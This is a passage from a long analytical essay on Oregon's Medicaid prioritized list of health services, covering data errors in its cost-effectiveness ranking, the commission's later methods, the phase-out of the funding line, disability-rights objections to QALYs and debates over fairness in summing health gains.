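Eddy also blamed the way Oregon had applied the method. According to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to his article, he cited errors in the cost data, imprecise descriptions of health states, the omission of values such as rescue, and misapplication of the method itself. Baker's summary adds overly broad categories and mistakes about how well and how long treatments worked.

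The Office of Technology Assessment found support for the complaint about data. Its clinical reviewers examined 35 of the 709 pairs on the later list, which relied on the same kind of estimate from doctors, and found the net benefit hard to justify from published evidence in 22 cases. Overestimates were as common as underestimates, so exaggeration by doctors does not fully explain the errors. In one case, the symptom listed for a tear in the lining of the anus was "cough, wheeze, or trouble breathing".

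The procedure made such errors likely. Panels of 3 to 14 clinicians supplied the estimates, and they relied on the medical literature for only 4 or 5 per cent of their judgements. Each pair went to a single panel, usually of specialists in that field, and other doctors did not systematically check the estimates. General paediatricians and family practitioners declined to provide outcome estimates, saying that the data for primary care were mostly unavailable.

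The five-year horizon caused a different kind of error. A sprained ankle will usually have healed after five years with or without treatment, so comparing patients at that point shows no benefit, however much pain the treatment relieved. In the formula, a benefit of zero makes the cost per QALY infinite. Better estimates couldn't have fixed this, because the doctors were estimating how patients would be after five years rather than while the injury lasted.

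Broad categories are a problem even when the data are accurate. *The Oregon Plan* observes that the benefit of a coronary bypass varies with the patient's age, risk factors and extent of disease. A health system usually has to decide whether to do a few more bypasses or a few more hip replacements, rather than choose one treatment over the other entirely, and a single average for each is little help with that decision.

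Eddy's own study of cervical cancer screening, which Baker reworks, shows how far an average can mislead. Compared with no screening, a test every four years costs about $10,000 per year of life gained, after discounting, and a test every year costs about $40,000. But moving from a test every two years to a test every year costs about $1.2 million per additional year of life, because the extra tests find so little that the others would have missed. A list with one line for annual screening would show only the $40,000 figure, not that nearly all the benefit comes from the first few tests.

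### Comparing the list with published studies

If poor data had distorted the list, its order should differ from the order that independent studies would give. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996) checked this in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness* for the 1990 draft and the three lists that followed it. They used rank correlations, which range from +1 (two lists have the same order) through 0 (their orders are unrelated) to −1 (one list is the reverse of the other).

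| List | Correlation with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data | Correlation with published estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | +0.99 | −0.08 |
| 1991 | +0.06 | +0.39 |
| 1992 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| 1993 | −0.03 | +0.24 |

The correlation of +0.99 between Oregon's ranking and its own cost-effectiveness estimates shows that the commission applied its formula almost without interference, so tampering or careless sorting can't explain the odd results. The correlation of −0.08 between the ranking and economists' findings shows that Oregon's estimates had essentially no relation to theirs.

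Some mismatch with the published estimates was inevitable, because published studies differ in their methods and often compare a treatment with an alternative treatment, while Oregon compared it with doing nothing. But the later lists suggest that these differences don't explain the whole gap. After the commissioners abandoned the formula and relied much more on their own judgement, their order moved closer to the published estimates, with a modest correlation of +0.39, although it no longer bore any relation to Oregon's own data. Their judgement seems to have been a better guide to cost-effectiveness than the formula.

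The rejection of the 1990 list is therefore weak evidence against ranking treatments by accurate measures of cost-effectiveness, because Oregon never ranked them that way. Better data would have changed the rank of many treatments, perhaps including tooth capping. But some cheap remedy for a minor problem would probably still have ranked beside the appendectomy, and the students' answers suggest that people would have objected to that too.

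## How Oregon rebuilt its list, and how the list is ending

After Oregon's commissioners withdrew the 1990 draft, they set the broad order of priorities themselves and used calculation only for the details. The commission had eleven members: five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four people representing patients and buyers of health care. It produced a new list in 1991 and another for the programme's launch in 1994, and it changed its method again in 2006. Each time, the members also moved treatments by hand when the computed rank looked wrong to them.

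### Seventeen categories

In 1991 the commission divided treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's evaluation, in the copy that Terdal submitted, each commissioner rated every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person who might need it, and how essential it was to a basic package. The commissioners then compared their ratings, discussed and revised them, and finally reordered some categories by agreement.

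The commission put each of its 709 condition-treatment pairs in one of 17 categories and ranked the pairs within each category by net benefit. The first category was for treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery, such as an appendectomy, and the second was for maternity care. Hip replacements were in the eleventh category, and treatment for viral warts was in the last. The commission called the first nine categories "essential", the next four "very important" and the last four "valuable to certain individuals".

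With cost removed from the calculation, the complaint about tooth capping no longer applied. But the categories had sharp cutoffs. A condition counted as fatal if at least 1 per cent of untreated patients died of it. A treatment that saved one patient in a hundred and did nothing for the rest would have a net benefit of about 0.01, and could still be classed as "essential". About a quarter of the pairs in the essential categories had a net benefit below 0.2.

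### What the commissioners moved

The commissioners then went through the list line by line, relying on professional judgement, their reading of what the public valued, and cost. They reported moving about a quarter of the pairs.

The Office doubted this figure. If three-quarters of the pairs had stayed put, they should have kept their order relative to one another, but almost no runs of neighbouring pairs had survived. Only 47 per cent of pairs ended up within 25 lines of their computed place, and 24 per cent were at least 100 lines away from it. These are some of the moves:

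| Treatment | Computed line | Final line |
|---|---|---|
| Lyme disease, medical treatment | 607 | 387 |
| Osteoporosis, medical treatment | 638 | 423 |
| Lice and scabies, medical treatment | 662 | 434 |
| Breast reconstruction after cancer surgery | 514 | 600 |
| Hepatorenal syndrome (kidney failure caused by liver disease), medical treatment | 166 | 606 |
| Cochlear implant for hearing loss | 518 | 689 |
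| Liver transplant for alcoholic cirrhosis | 263 | 690 |

Some of these moves corrected mistakes. Line 166 was far too high for hepatorenal syndrome, which many clinicians regard as untreatable. But medical results can't explain why the commission placed liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis more than 300 lines away from transplants for other cirrhosis, which it left at line 366. The two succeed about equally often. The final list shows only line numbers, so a reader could not tell which moves were corrections and which were moral judgements.

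Cost also affected the ranking again at this stage, evidently because the commissioners still thought it should carry some weight. Of the 25 pairs that cost $100,000 or more, 15 fell by at least 100 lines, while pairs costing under $1,000 were more likely to rise than to fall.

With the funding line at 587, the hand adjustments moved 30 pairs into coverage and 30 others out of it, but correcting the contradictory answers in the telephone survey had not changed any treatment's coverage.

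Net benefit, which the survey had helped to produce, mattered little in the final ranking. A pair's final rank had a correlation of 0.85 with its category and 0.47 with its net benefit. This was mainly because of the categories, since the correlation for net benefit was already only 0.41 before the commissioners moved anything. The hand adjustments then scrambled the order within the categories, the only place where net benefit was supposed to decide. Net benefit still mattered at the extremes, since no pair below line 600 had a net benefit of 0.6 or more.

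### The 1994 list

Federal officials refused the 1991 plan on disability grounds, and Oregon had to remove the survey results. DiPrete and Coffman write that federal lawyers would accept only two factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The commissioners did not think their earlier method was biased, but they agreed to the change so that the Medicaid expansion could go ahead.

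A computer sorted the treatments on those two factors. The commissioners then moved about 75 per cent of the lines by hand, according to the Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*. That is unsurprising, because such a sort ranks treatments that prevent no deaths by cost alone, so a hip replacement and a cosmetic operation at the same price would rank equally.

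DiPrete and Coffman say that the public's values returned to the list through the commissioners' judgement. Perhaps they did, but after 1994 those values, and any biases in them, would have reached the list through the opinions of eleven people, which nobody could check. The survey weights had serious faults too, but the Office could find them because Oregon had published the questions, the answers and the arithmetic.

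The commission went on revising the list every two years. It moved cochlear implants up, for example, when better evidence on their results appeared.

### The 2006 formula

In 2005 the commission decided to give higher priority to prevention and to managing long-term illness. It defined nine new categories and gave each a weight.

| Category | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maternity and newborn care | 100 | Prenatal care |
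| Prevention and early detection | 95 | Immunisation |
| Chronic disease management | 75 | Treatment for diabetes |
| Reproductive services | 70 | Contraception |
| Comfort care | 65 | Hospice care |
| Fatal conditions | 40 | Appendectomy |
| Nonfatal conditions | 20 | Treatment of closed fractures |
| Conditions that clear up on their own | 5 | Treatment for nappy rash |
| Care with little or no effect | 1 | Treatment for viral warts |

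The weight multiplies a score based on doctors' ratings:

score = category weight × (healthy life + suffering + effects on others + vulnerability + prevention of complications) × effectiveness × need for service

Healthy life is scored from 0 to 10, and the other terms in the brackets from 0 to 5. Prevention of complications counts only in the categories for fatal conditions (weighted 40) and nonfatal conditions (weighted 20). Effectiveness is scored from 0 to 5. Need for service is the share of cases that require medical care, from 0 to 1, and cost is used only to break ties.

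The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List of Health Services Methodology* (2013), published by the state agency that runs Medicaid, works through two examples:

- Schizophrenia: 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600
- Minor sprains: 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2

Schizophrenia scores 1,800 times as high as sprains. The category weight contributes a factor of 15, the bracketed terms a factor of 8, need for service a factor of 10 and effectiveness a factor of 1.5. The ratings leave a lot of room for judgement. Schizophrenia gets 0 for vulnerability, although that criterion covers people with certain debilitating illnesses. A rating of 5 would have raised its score to 4,725.

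The new weights reversed the priorities of 1991. Appendectomies, once the model example of the top category, were now in the sixth. To match schizophrenia's 3,600 points, an appendectomy has to score nearly twice as much on everything except the category weight.

The 1990 draft had caused an uproar, but the commission's review reports no objection to the new direction from its five focus groups or the managed care plans. One likely reason is that the new ranking hardly changed what Medicaid paid for. Schizophrenia rose from line 159 to line 27, but Medicaid already paid for its treatment at line 159. DiPrete and Coffman expected the set of unfunded services to stay virtually unchanged.

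### Better, or a closer fit?

Under the new method, the commissioners adjusted fewer than 5 per cent of lines by hand. That fall is much less impressive than it looks, because the commissioners had designed the formula to agree with their own judgments.

According to the commission's review, its members began by setting out what they thought the new list should look like. Once the ratings were in, a group of members looked for a way to mix treatments from different categories, and they chose the category weights because these put most treatments where the members thought they belonged. The members then counted how many lines they still wanted to move. The ratings left more room than the weights to fit the list to the members' expectations, because there were up to seven for each of 710 lines, nearly 5,000 in all, and the commission's own doctors reviewed every one.

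The comparison with 1994 also makes the new formula look better than it should. Federal lawyers had restricted the earlier sort to two factors, so almost any method that considered suffering and effectiveness would have needed fewer corrections.

Nine weights, however, are far too few to put hundreds of lines exactly where the commissioners wanted them. Unless the doctors adjusted their ratings to get the ranks they had in mind, the close fit means that the commissioners' judgements followed a fairly regular pattern and that the formula captured it. The formula also made disagreements easier to locate. Someone who thinks schizophrenia ranks too high can dispute the 75 for its category or the 8 for healthy life, whereas the 1994 list usually gave only a line number to dispute.

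A fair test would have fixed the weights, scored treatments that the commissioners had not yet ranked, and counted how many of those treatments the commissioners wanted to move. The commission reported no such test in its review. Developers of reward models commonly run this kind of test by checking the model against human choices they kept out of its training. Even a good result would have shown only that the formula could predict the views of eleven people. The evidence that others shared those views was weak. The commission sent a survey to more than 200 doctors, hospitals and other interested parties, but only 31 replied, 30 of whom supported the new emphasis.

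The criteria could also change while the formula stayed the same. In 2006 "impact on healthy life" meant how much harm the condition would do if nobody treated it. By 2013 the official definition was how much good the treatment would do. A serious disease with a weak treatment scores high under the old definition and low under the new one. The new definition also counts effectiveness twice, since the formula already multiplies by it.

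### What the list saved

The scheme's founders wanted the state to respond to a shortage of money by covering fewer services, instead of removing people from Medicaid or underpaying doctors. Legislators would decide how far down the list the money went. Former governor Kitzhaber explains in *The Oregon Health Plan* that they could not rearrange the list itself.

The savings were modest. DiPrete and Coffman cite an actuary's estimate that covering the funded part of the list cost about 90 per cent as much as covering all of it. Much of the most expensive care ranked high, and the state paid for diagnosis whatever the illness turned out to be.

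Moving the coverage line further up the list would have let the state cover few additional people. In 2006 a group convened by the governor's office looked at a reduced package for low-income adults who did not qualify for standard Medicaid. Enrolment in their programme had fallen from over 100,000 to under 24,000 in three years as money ran short, so the state was covering fewer people, which the list was supposed to prevent. The group found that removing more than 200 further lines from coverage would pay for only about 4,000 more people, and decided that it was not worth it.

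Federal officials were part of the reason. In 2007 DiPrete and Coffman complained that the federal government was reluctant to let Oregon reduce benefits when revenue fell. The Oregon Health Authority says that in 2012 federal officials stopped letting the state reduce benefits by moving the funding line, which has not moved since.

| List | Lines | Last funded line |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 proposal | 709 | 587 |
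| 2005–07 | 710 | 530 |
| 2012–13 | 692 | 498 |
| 2026 | 641 | 470 |

The last funded line has a lower number now than in 2012 because the commission has merged and rearranged lines, not because coverage has shrunk. Federal terms from 2012 fixed the line by naming the conditions on either side of it, chronic sinusitis and a group of eye conditions. From then on, the order of treatments far from the line had no effect on what Medicaid paid for. The commission could still change coverage by moving a treatment across the line, but legislators could no longer use the list to fit the programme to the budget.

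### The end of the funding line

Oregon is the only state with such a list. It needs a federal waiver to use it because ordinary Medicaid rules don't let a state refuse necessary care for ranking too low. When the federal government renewed the waiver in 2022, it required Oregon to phase out the part that allows this by 1 January 2027. COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025) reports that the state agency first intended to keep the list under ordinary Medicaid rules and later changed its mind. COHO is an association of health plans, which have an interest in keeping the list.

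In August 2025 the agency set up a workgroup of 13 people to advise on the change. Its first recommendation, to keep the list if possible, passed by six votes to two with three abstentions. The Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project Workgroup Recommendations* (2025) records the votes by name. All six supporters came from organisations that manage medical or dental care for Medicaid members. The two opponents came from a disability rights group and a legal aid organisation. The member from the commission that maintains the list abstained. A published cut-off gives a health plan a simple and defensible reason to refuse treatment, and makes it harder for a patient's lawyer to argue that this particular patient needs the care.

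There was also a dispute about what federal officials required. In *Prioritized List Conversation Follow-Ups*, Oregon's Medicaid director, Sandoe (2025), asked them whether the state could transfer the list into its Medicaid plan, the document that sets out what a state covers. In January 2026 they answered no. The plan had to describe coverage under the standard benefit categories, and nobody could refuse a treatment because it fell below the funding line. Oregon could still use the list as a guide to which treatments are medically necessary.

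The agency told legislators that Oregon had to give up both the funding line and the ranking (Oregon, 2026). It supported House Bill 4003, which would have removed them from state law. Critics replied that federal officials had asked for less than this and that the state could comply without a new law. The correspondence partly supports the critics, since it doesn't forbid Oregon to publish a ranked list as clinical guidance. But it is hard to see what purpose the ranking would serve without a funding line, because a treatment at line 400 would be no less likely to be covered than one at line 300.

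The bill failed when the legislature adjourned on 6 March 2026. The agency said in its *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Report* (2026) that it would carry out the bill's requirements anyway. The draft phase-out plan in Wilson's *Notice of Intent* (2026) set a deadline of 1 October for sending the necessary changes to federal officials. They then have 90 days to review the changes, which leaves almost no time to spare before 1 January.

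Oregon will keep the name "Prioritized List" for an unranked set of conditions, treatments and clinical criteria. Members will keep all their current coverage, and adults will gain some treatments from below the line, including care for fibromyalgia and tension headaches. The change would raise the per-member rates that the state pays health plans by 0.7 per cent, according to Wilson's draft.

That is much less than the 10 per cent of costs that lay below the line in 2007, though the two estimates aren't directly comparable. Hathi and Sandoe (2026), in *The Prioritized List of Health Services and the Benefit Update Project (BUP)*, point out that some unfunded treatments will stay excluded because the state considers them unnecessary, and that members under 21 have had access to all necessary care since 2023. Plans also already made exceptions, such as paying for allergy shots when they would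 help a patient's asthma. Still, the low cost suggests that by 2026 the funding line excluded little care that another state's Medicaid programme would have paid for.

The list is ending just as Oregon faces the kind of shortage the list's founders had in mind. Federal cuts have left a $421 million gap in the state's next two-year Medicaid budget, and the governor wants to close it without removing people from coverage. *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts* (Templeton, 2026) reports that the governor's advisers produced more than 40 options in July but did not agree on which to choose. A 2 per cent cut across the board had the most support. *Facing cuts, Oregon could limit special Medicaid programs* (Dawson, 2026) reports that by 19 November health officials were planning to cut back special benefits that the Biden administration had approved.

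Another option was to stop covering dental care for adults, which would save nearly $88 million. Federal rules allow this because adult dental care is an optional benefit, but since 2012 they have not let Oregon drop the lowest funded lines of its list. The cut would include routine dental examinations, which the 2006 method puts in its second-highest category.

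## Disability and averaged public values

Oregon needed federal permission for its plan, and the federal government refused it on 3 August 1992. Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, told Governor Barbara Roberts that he supported many parts of the plan but could not approve it until the state dealt with problems under the Americans with Disabilities Act. This 1990 civil rights law forbids state programmes to discriminate because of disability. Sullivan enclosed a legal analysis, which Terdal later sent to Oregon's legislators.

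### The federal objections

The department's lawyers argued that Oregon had based its list in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a nondisabled person's. They wrote that the telephone survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities", because people without a disability tend to underrate life with one. Oregon's commission had noticed the same pattern in its results. The state's lawyers did not dispute the bias and argued only that its effect on the ranking was limited.

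Federal lawyers also objected to "quality of life" and "ability to function", two values from the public consultation that the commissioners had used to rank the categories and to move treatments by hand. *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA* (Roggin, 1994) gives their definitions, which cover independence, productivity and functional capacity. A treatment that keeps a paralysed person alive but still paralysed does badly by these standards.

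The lawyers also objected, less convincingly, that the commission had moved treatments for "severe or exacerbated conditions" down the list. They called this phrase almost the definition of a disability. The commission said it made these moves where treatment of an advanced condition had ranked above prevention. Putting prevention first does not imply contempt for disabled people, though it does give lower priority to people who are already ill.

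Oregon had to change two rankings. One was the low place of liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis, since the law can count alcoholism as a disability. The other was life support for babies under 500 grams and 23 weeks' gestation, which was at line 708, while care for larger babies was at line 22. Oregon answered that only one in ten of the smallest babies survive and that the survivors are likely to be disabled. The survival rate is a reason to doubt that the treatment works, but the likelihood of disability is the kind of reason the lawyers had objected to.

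### What the 0.5 test measured

To show that the survey affected the ranking, the lawyers cited the test that set every survey value to 0.5. More than 120 services moved at least 30 places, including more than 50 that moved at least 50 places and one that moved 161. Roggin attributes this test to the federal department, but the department attributed it to Oregon in its own analysis.

The test measures how much the survey influenced the ranking, not whether the survey was biased. Giving every outcome the same value removes any accurate information in the ratings along with any prejudice. If only disabled people had answered the survey, replacing their ratings with 0.5 would also have moved many services. According to Roggin, the legal scholar Alexander Capron objected that a constant falsely suggests that people regard all outcomes as equally beneficial. The figures also don't show how many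 services crossed the funding line.

But the size of the effect hardly mattered under the department's standard, which required Oregon to show that forbidden factors had "no effect on the list". Since the state had not disputed the bias, proof that the survey had influenced the ranking at all was enough for Oregon to fail.

### Oregon's reply

Roberts answered in the *New York Times* eight days later. She argued that disability groups had helped set the priorities, that the Office of Technology Assessment had found a preference for preventing and treating disabilities, and that the plan would not apply to disabled people until 1993. Sullivan replied that the delay covered only people on one federal benefit, and that many disability organisations had written to him to object.

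Some observers suspected that the Bush administration was using disability to stop a plan it disliked for other reasons. Peters, in *Health Care Rationing and Disability Rights*, reports that much of the government's reasoning had appeared in a memo from a pro-life litigation centre the previous December. Politics may have played a part, but the objection persisted under Bill Clinton, who had strongly supported the plan as a candidate. His officials still kept the survey out and added restrictions of their own.

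Oregon submitted a new version in November 1992. It ranked treatments first by whether they prevented death, then by whether they returned the patient to a symptom-free state, and then by cost. It also merged the liver transplants into one line and the low-weight babies into another. Education Week's *State News Roundup* (1993) reports that 71 disability and other advocacy groups wrote to Clinton to oppose the plan.

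His administration approved it on 19 March 1993 with 29 conditions, one of which removed the criterion about symptoms out of concern that people with permanent disabilities can never be free of them. Oregon had tried to avoid this problem by defining the goal as the patient's health before the illness, so a blind person cured of pneumonia would count as fully recovered. But the criterion would still have lowered the rank of treatments for illnesses that leave survivors disabled.

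The 1992 analysis allowed prevention of death, cost, the length of hospital stays, and any neutral factor that did not take disability into account or particularly exclude disabled people. DiPrete and Coffman later recalled only the first two. Their account better fits the criteria left after the 1993 conditions, but even then the commissioners could consider medical effectiveness when they moved treatments by hand.

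The department relied on a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Alexander v. Choate*, for its idea of a neutral factor. The Court had let Tennessee reduce the hospital days that Medicaid covered from 20 to 14, although 27 per cent of disabled patients needed more than 14 days, compared with 8 per cent of others. So a state could adopt a rule that disadvantaged disabled people more than others, provided it did not use their disability as a reason. The right not to have one's disability used in this way limited Oregon's ranking without being a term in its formula, and a larger total of health could not justify violating it.

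### Ratings from people with experience

*Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* provides better evidence of bias than the 0.5 test. Interviewers had asked participants which of the problems they had experienced, so the Office could compare the two groups' weights. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Never had it | Had it | Number who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker or wheelchair under your own control | −0.385 | −0.238 | 78 |
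| In bed, or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else | −0.564 | −0.504 | 74 |
| Trouble with sexual interest or performance | −0.284 | −0.207 | 85 |
| Cough, wheeze or trouble breathing | −0.338 | −0.271 | 294 |
| Often depressed or upset | −0.329 | −0.319 | 256 |
| Glasses or contact lenses | −0.078 | −0.044 | 689 |
| Bad burn over large areas of the body | −0.372 | −0.399 | 30 |

The Office found 12 statistically significant differences, and in all of them people with experience gave the milder rating. They gave the more severe rating for four items, including burns, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

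"Experience" was a loose category. It included 441 people who had stayed in a hospital or nursing home, most of whom had presumably gone home again. Someone who once used a walker for a broken leg counted alongside someone who had used a wheelchair for 30 years. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about lifelong disability.

Allhoff (2005), in *The Oregon Plan and QALYs*, argues that such a bias is harmless because only the order of treatments matters, and the error cancels out if healthy people underrate every condition consistently. But the gap in the table varies by condition. It is 0.147 for a walker or wheelchair, 0.010 for depression, and slightly negative for burns.

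Even a uniform bias would not cancel out when treatments are ranked. Allhoff imagines a state of health that healthy people rate at 0.6 and patients rate at 0.8. Extending someone's life by ten years in that state produces 6 QALYs by the healthy people's rating and 8 by the patients'. A treatment that gives someone seven years in full health produces 7 QALYs, so it would rank higher than the first treatment by the healthy people's rating and lower by the patients'.

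Surveying more people would not have helped, because even ten thousand interviews with the same mix of people would have given much the same average. For the walker or wheelchair, 922 participants had no experience and 78 did, so the average of −0.373 is close to the rating from those without experience. Most participants wore glasses or contact lenses, so the average for those, −0.055, is closer to the rating from people who knew what they were rating. Averaging the whole public's ratings therefore relies mostly on informed ratings for common problems and mostly on uninformed ones for uncommon disabilities.

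### Whose rating should count?

The obvious remedy is to ask people who live with the condition. They know how it affects an ordinary day, while others may picture the shock of losing an ability and forget that people adapt by learning new skills and finding new pleasures.

But adaptation can also mean settling for less. A person may report a good life because she has stopped hoping to walk to the shops, and a health system should hesitate before treating her report as a reason not to help her walk. The public pay for the system and may need any part of it one day, which is a good reason to let them decide how much to spend on rehabilitation, but it does not make their guesses about life with paralysis more accurate.

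Using patients' ratings would not consistently favour disabled people. When the Office used only the ratings of people with experience, treatments usually moved down the list, because relieving a problem rated as milder produces a smaller benefit. Three treatments gained coverage and three lost it.

Even with different raters, one number would still represent people with very different lives. Allhoff points out that losing a leg would probably affect a keen runner more than someone who rarely exercises. Oregon's general ratings could not reflect this difference.

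### The double jeopardy argument

Better ratings would not answer the British philosopher John Harris, who argued in 1987 that QALYs expose disabled people to double jeopardy. Suppose two women have the same fatal illness, and treatment would give either of them ten more years. One would be in full health. The other would still use a wheelchair, which she controls herself. With Oregon's average weight, treating the first woman produces 10 QALYs, and treating the second produces 10 × (1 − 0.373) = 6.27. The argument runs as follows:

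1. When money is short, the QALY rule favours the treatment that produces more QALYs.
2. A year with a disability produces fewer QALYs than a year in full health.
3. If there is money to treat only one of the women, the rule therefore chooses the one without a disability, although each would gain ten years.
4. Both women want to go on living, and neither deserves her misfortune.
5. It is unjust to make one undeserved misfortune the reason for imposing another.

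Harris concluded that the rule is unjust. Using the ratings of people with experience would raise the second woman's total to 7.62, but she would still lose.

In 1995 Peter Singer and three colleagues disputed the claim that QALYs are unjust to disabled people. They argued that self-interested people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose QALYs, because each could expect more good life that way. This argument depends on the weights being right, since nobody would gain by giving up years that are worth more to the person living them than the formula assumes. People may also want assurance that the health system would not pass them over if they became disabled. In the American interviews by Damschroder and colleagues, people who directly compared saving disabled and non-disabled people tended to value the two almost equally.

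Another reply is that health systems usually rank treatments, not patients. Oregon had one line for appendectomies, whether or not the patient used a wheelchair, so its list would not have ranked one of Harris's two patients above the other. This is a good defence of much ordinary use of QALYs, but it fails where the illness leaves survivors disabled. Oregon's 1991 list explicitly placed treatments that prevented death with full recovery in the first category and those that prevented death without full recovery in the third.

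Harris's last premise may also rule out too much. Peters notes that disabilities can make other treatments less effective, as diabetes does with some treatments for serious heart disease. If a disability may never be the reason for a lower priority, then survival rates often couldn't be used to set priorities either. Peters thinks the case against using them is surprisingly strong but accepts their use in proper circumstances. He expects courts to reject quality-of-life scores for ranking life-saving care, but he insists that quality of life remains relevant even to those rankings.

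Harris's hardest cases include patients in a persistent vegetative state. Few people would value ten years of permanent unconsciousness as highly as ten years in a wheelchair, so most of his sympathisers probably accept some discount for the unconscious years. They can limit the discount by asking whether the patient would want to go on living. The woman in the wheelchair wants to, so on that view her ten years should count in full.

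### Equal value of life years gained

Simply giving her years a weight of 1 creates a new problem. The QALY uses one weight both for saving a person's life and for improving it, so raising the value of one lowers the value of the other. The table shows QALYs over ten years for the woman in the wheelchair, and then what happens when the two uses have separate weights:

| Method | Saving her life | Ending her need for the wheelchair |
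|---|---|---|
| Oregon's average weight | 6.27 | 3.73 |
| Weight from people with experience | 7.62 | 2.38 |
| Wheelchair years weighted as full health | 10 | 0 |
| Equal value for added years | 10 | 3.73 |

The first three rows each add up to 10. If years in a wheelchair count as full health, a treatment that lets her walk again has no value.

The equal value of life years gained avoids this by giving each added year of life the same weight for every patient. It still uses ordinary health-state weights for improvements in years the patient would have lived anyway. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, adopted the measure in 2018 and reports it alongside the QALY. It weights each added year at about 0.85, the average for the American population, instead of the 1 in the table.

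Using separate weights makes the measure inconsistent. Suppose one treatment saves the woman's life and a second then removes her need for a wheelchair. Counted separately, they are worth 10 + 3.73 = 13.73. A single treatment that did both would leave her with the same life but be worth only 10, because the measure ignores the quality of added years.

For the same reason, the measure can't distinguish between two drugs that each add ten years if one leaves patients in constant pain and the other does not, though patients would certainly care about the difference. Reporting QALYs as well shows this difference, but someone must then decide which figure to follow when the two conflict.

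Valuing added years equally also doesn't address a problem that Peters raises about care that isn't life-saving. A permanent disability can limit how much a patient improves, so the same successful therapy produces a smaller gain in quality of life for her than for someone otherwise healthy.

### Limits in American law

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the research institute it created, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to recommend care or call it cost-effective. It also bars the health secretary from using such a threshold to decide coverage under Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. Both bans include similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. Neither applies to coverage decisions in state Medicaid programmes such as Oregon's.

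Thirty years after the refusal, the same dispute returned when Oregon applied to renew its federal permission. In its *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022), the National Council on Disability objected to what it described as the state's continued use of QALYs in coverage decisions, and advised federal officials to withhold approval. The Council, an independent federal agency, had first proposed the Americans with Disabilities Act.

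In May 2024 the federal health department issued a broader rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, an older disability law that covers organisations receiving federal money, including state Medicaid agencies. The rule barred these organisations from denying people care, or giving them unequal access to it, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. This would rule out choosing between Harris's two patients by comparing 10 with 6.27. The rule did not generally forbid officials to measure how much a treatment improves quality of life. Texas and 16 other states sued that September over the wider set of regulations, mainly because of other provisions.

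Oregon's Senate Bill 1508, passed in early 2024, went further. According to the Oregon Legislature's *Relating to health care*, the commission may not rely on general quality-of-life measures when it ranks treatments, or on research that uses or refers to them, unless it meets specified conditions. Oregon had dropped its own survey in 1992, so the remaining concern was studies done elsewhere. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1508 A Staff Measure Summary* notes a practical difficulty, since a review combining many studies may include some that used QALYs.

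Under the wider ban, the commission may have to disregard sound evidence about pain or survival because the same study contains a QALY calculation. Critics also argued that the bill would weaken efforts to limit drug prices (The Lund Report, *Bill targets health care cost-control measure critics call discriminatory*, 2024). In slides from May, the State of Oregon (2024) took a more moderate position, warning that QALYs can lower the scores of older and disabled people when officials use them without proper caution.

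The bill took effect on 1 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *OR SB1508* (2024). It remains law in 2026, but the ranking it was written to govern is due to end by 1 January 2027. The 2010 limits still apply to Medicare and the research institute.

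## Severity and fairness in adding up health gains

After weighting health states, analysts calculating QALYs add up different people's gains as if it did not matter who received them. This step would be open to dispute even if everyone, including disabled people, agreed on the weights.

### The equal-QALY rule

Under the usual rule, a QALY counts the same whoever gets it. Giving one patient ten QALYs is worth as much as giving ten patients one QALY each, whether they are close to death or only mildly unwell. The rule is appealing partly because it stops officials from favouring people they consider more deserving.

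Nord and colleagues point out that the rule assumes society does not care how health is shared out. A number of QALYs can measure either the health a treatment produces, which is the sum of what each patient would gain in their own eyes, or how much society values the treatment. Economists who rank treatments by cost per QALY usually measure the health produced and treat it as the value to society. The two are equal only if the assumption holds.

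The McMaster scale, a set of health-state weights from 1982, gives needing a hearing aid a weight of about 0.87. Suppose a health service can afford either to save one person's life or to cure eight people of mild deafness, and all of them will live another 40 years:

- Saving one life: 1 × 40 = 40 QALYs
- Curing eight people: 8 × 0.13 × 40 = 41.6 QALYs

By this sum, the service should restore the eight people's hearing and let the other person die. Nord and colleagues thought most people would reject such trade-offs. Raising the weight only increases the number of cures needed to outweigh saving one life. If needing a hearing aid had a weight of 0.99, curing 101 people would be enough.

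### How people share out care

In Nord and colleagues' survey, Norwegians and Australians compared saving lives with curing chronic illness. One of the conditions left people unable to work, with mild pain and trouble walking. The researchers looked up similar states on three existing scales, and the weights they found imply very different exchanges:

| Scale | Weight | Cures worth one life |
|---|---|---|
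| McMaster | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Quality of Well-Being | 0.65 to 0.71 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Rosser/Kind | 0.935 | 15 |

The public's answers came closest to the Rosser/Kind weights for all four conditions in the survey. For three of the four, the Norwegian and Australian answers implied weights within 0.05 of each other, which is encouraging for a survey with so few replies. But a gap of 0.05 is large near the top of the scale, because a weight of 0.90 means that ten cures count as much as saving one life, while a weight of 0.95 means that it takes twenty.

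People also object to simply adding up health gains when nobody is more ill than anyone else. Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, described a population at low risk of colon cancer. The budget would pay for either a cheap screening test for everyone, saving 1,000 lives, or a better test for half of them, saving 1,100. Fifty-six per cent of prospective jurors, 53 per cent of medical ethicists and 41 per cent of experts in medical decision-making chose the cheap test for everyone. Most of those who chose it gave fairness as their reason.

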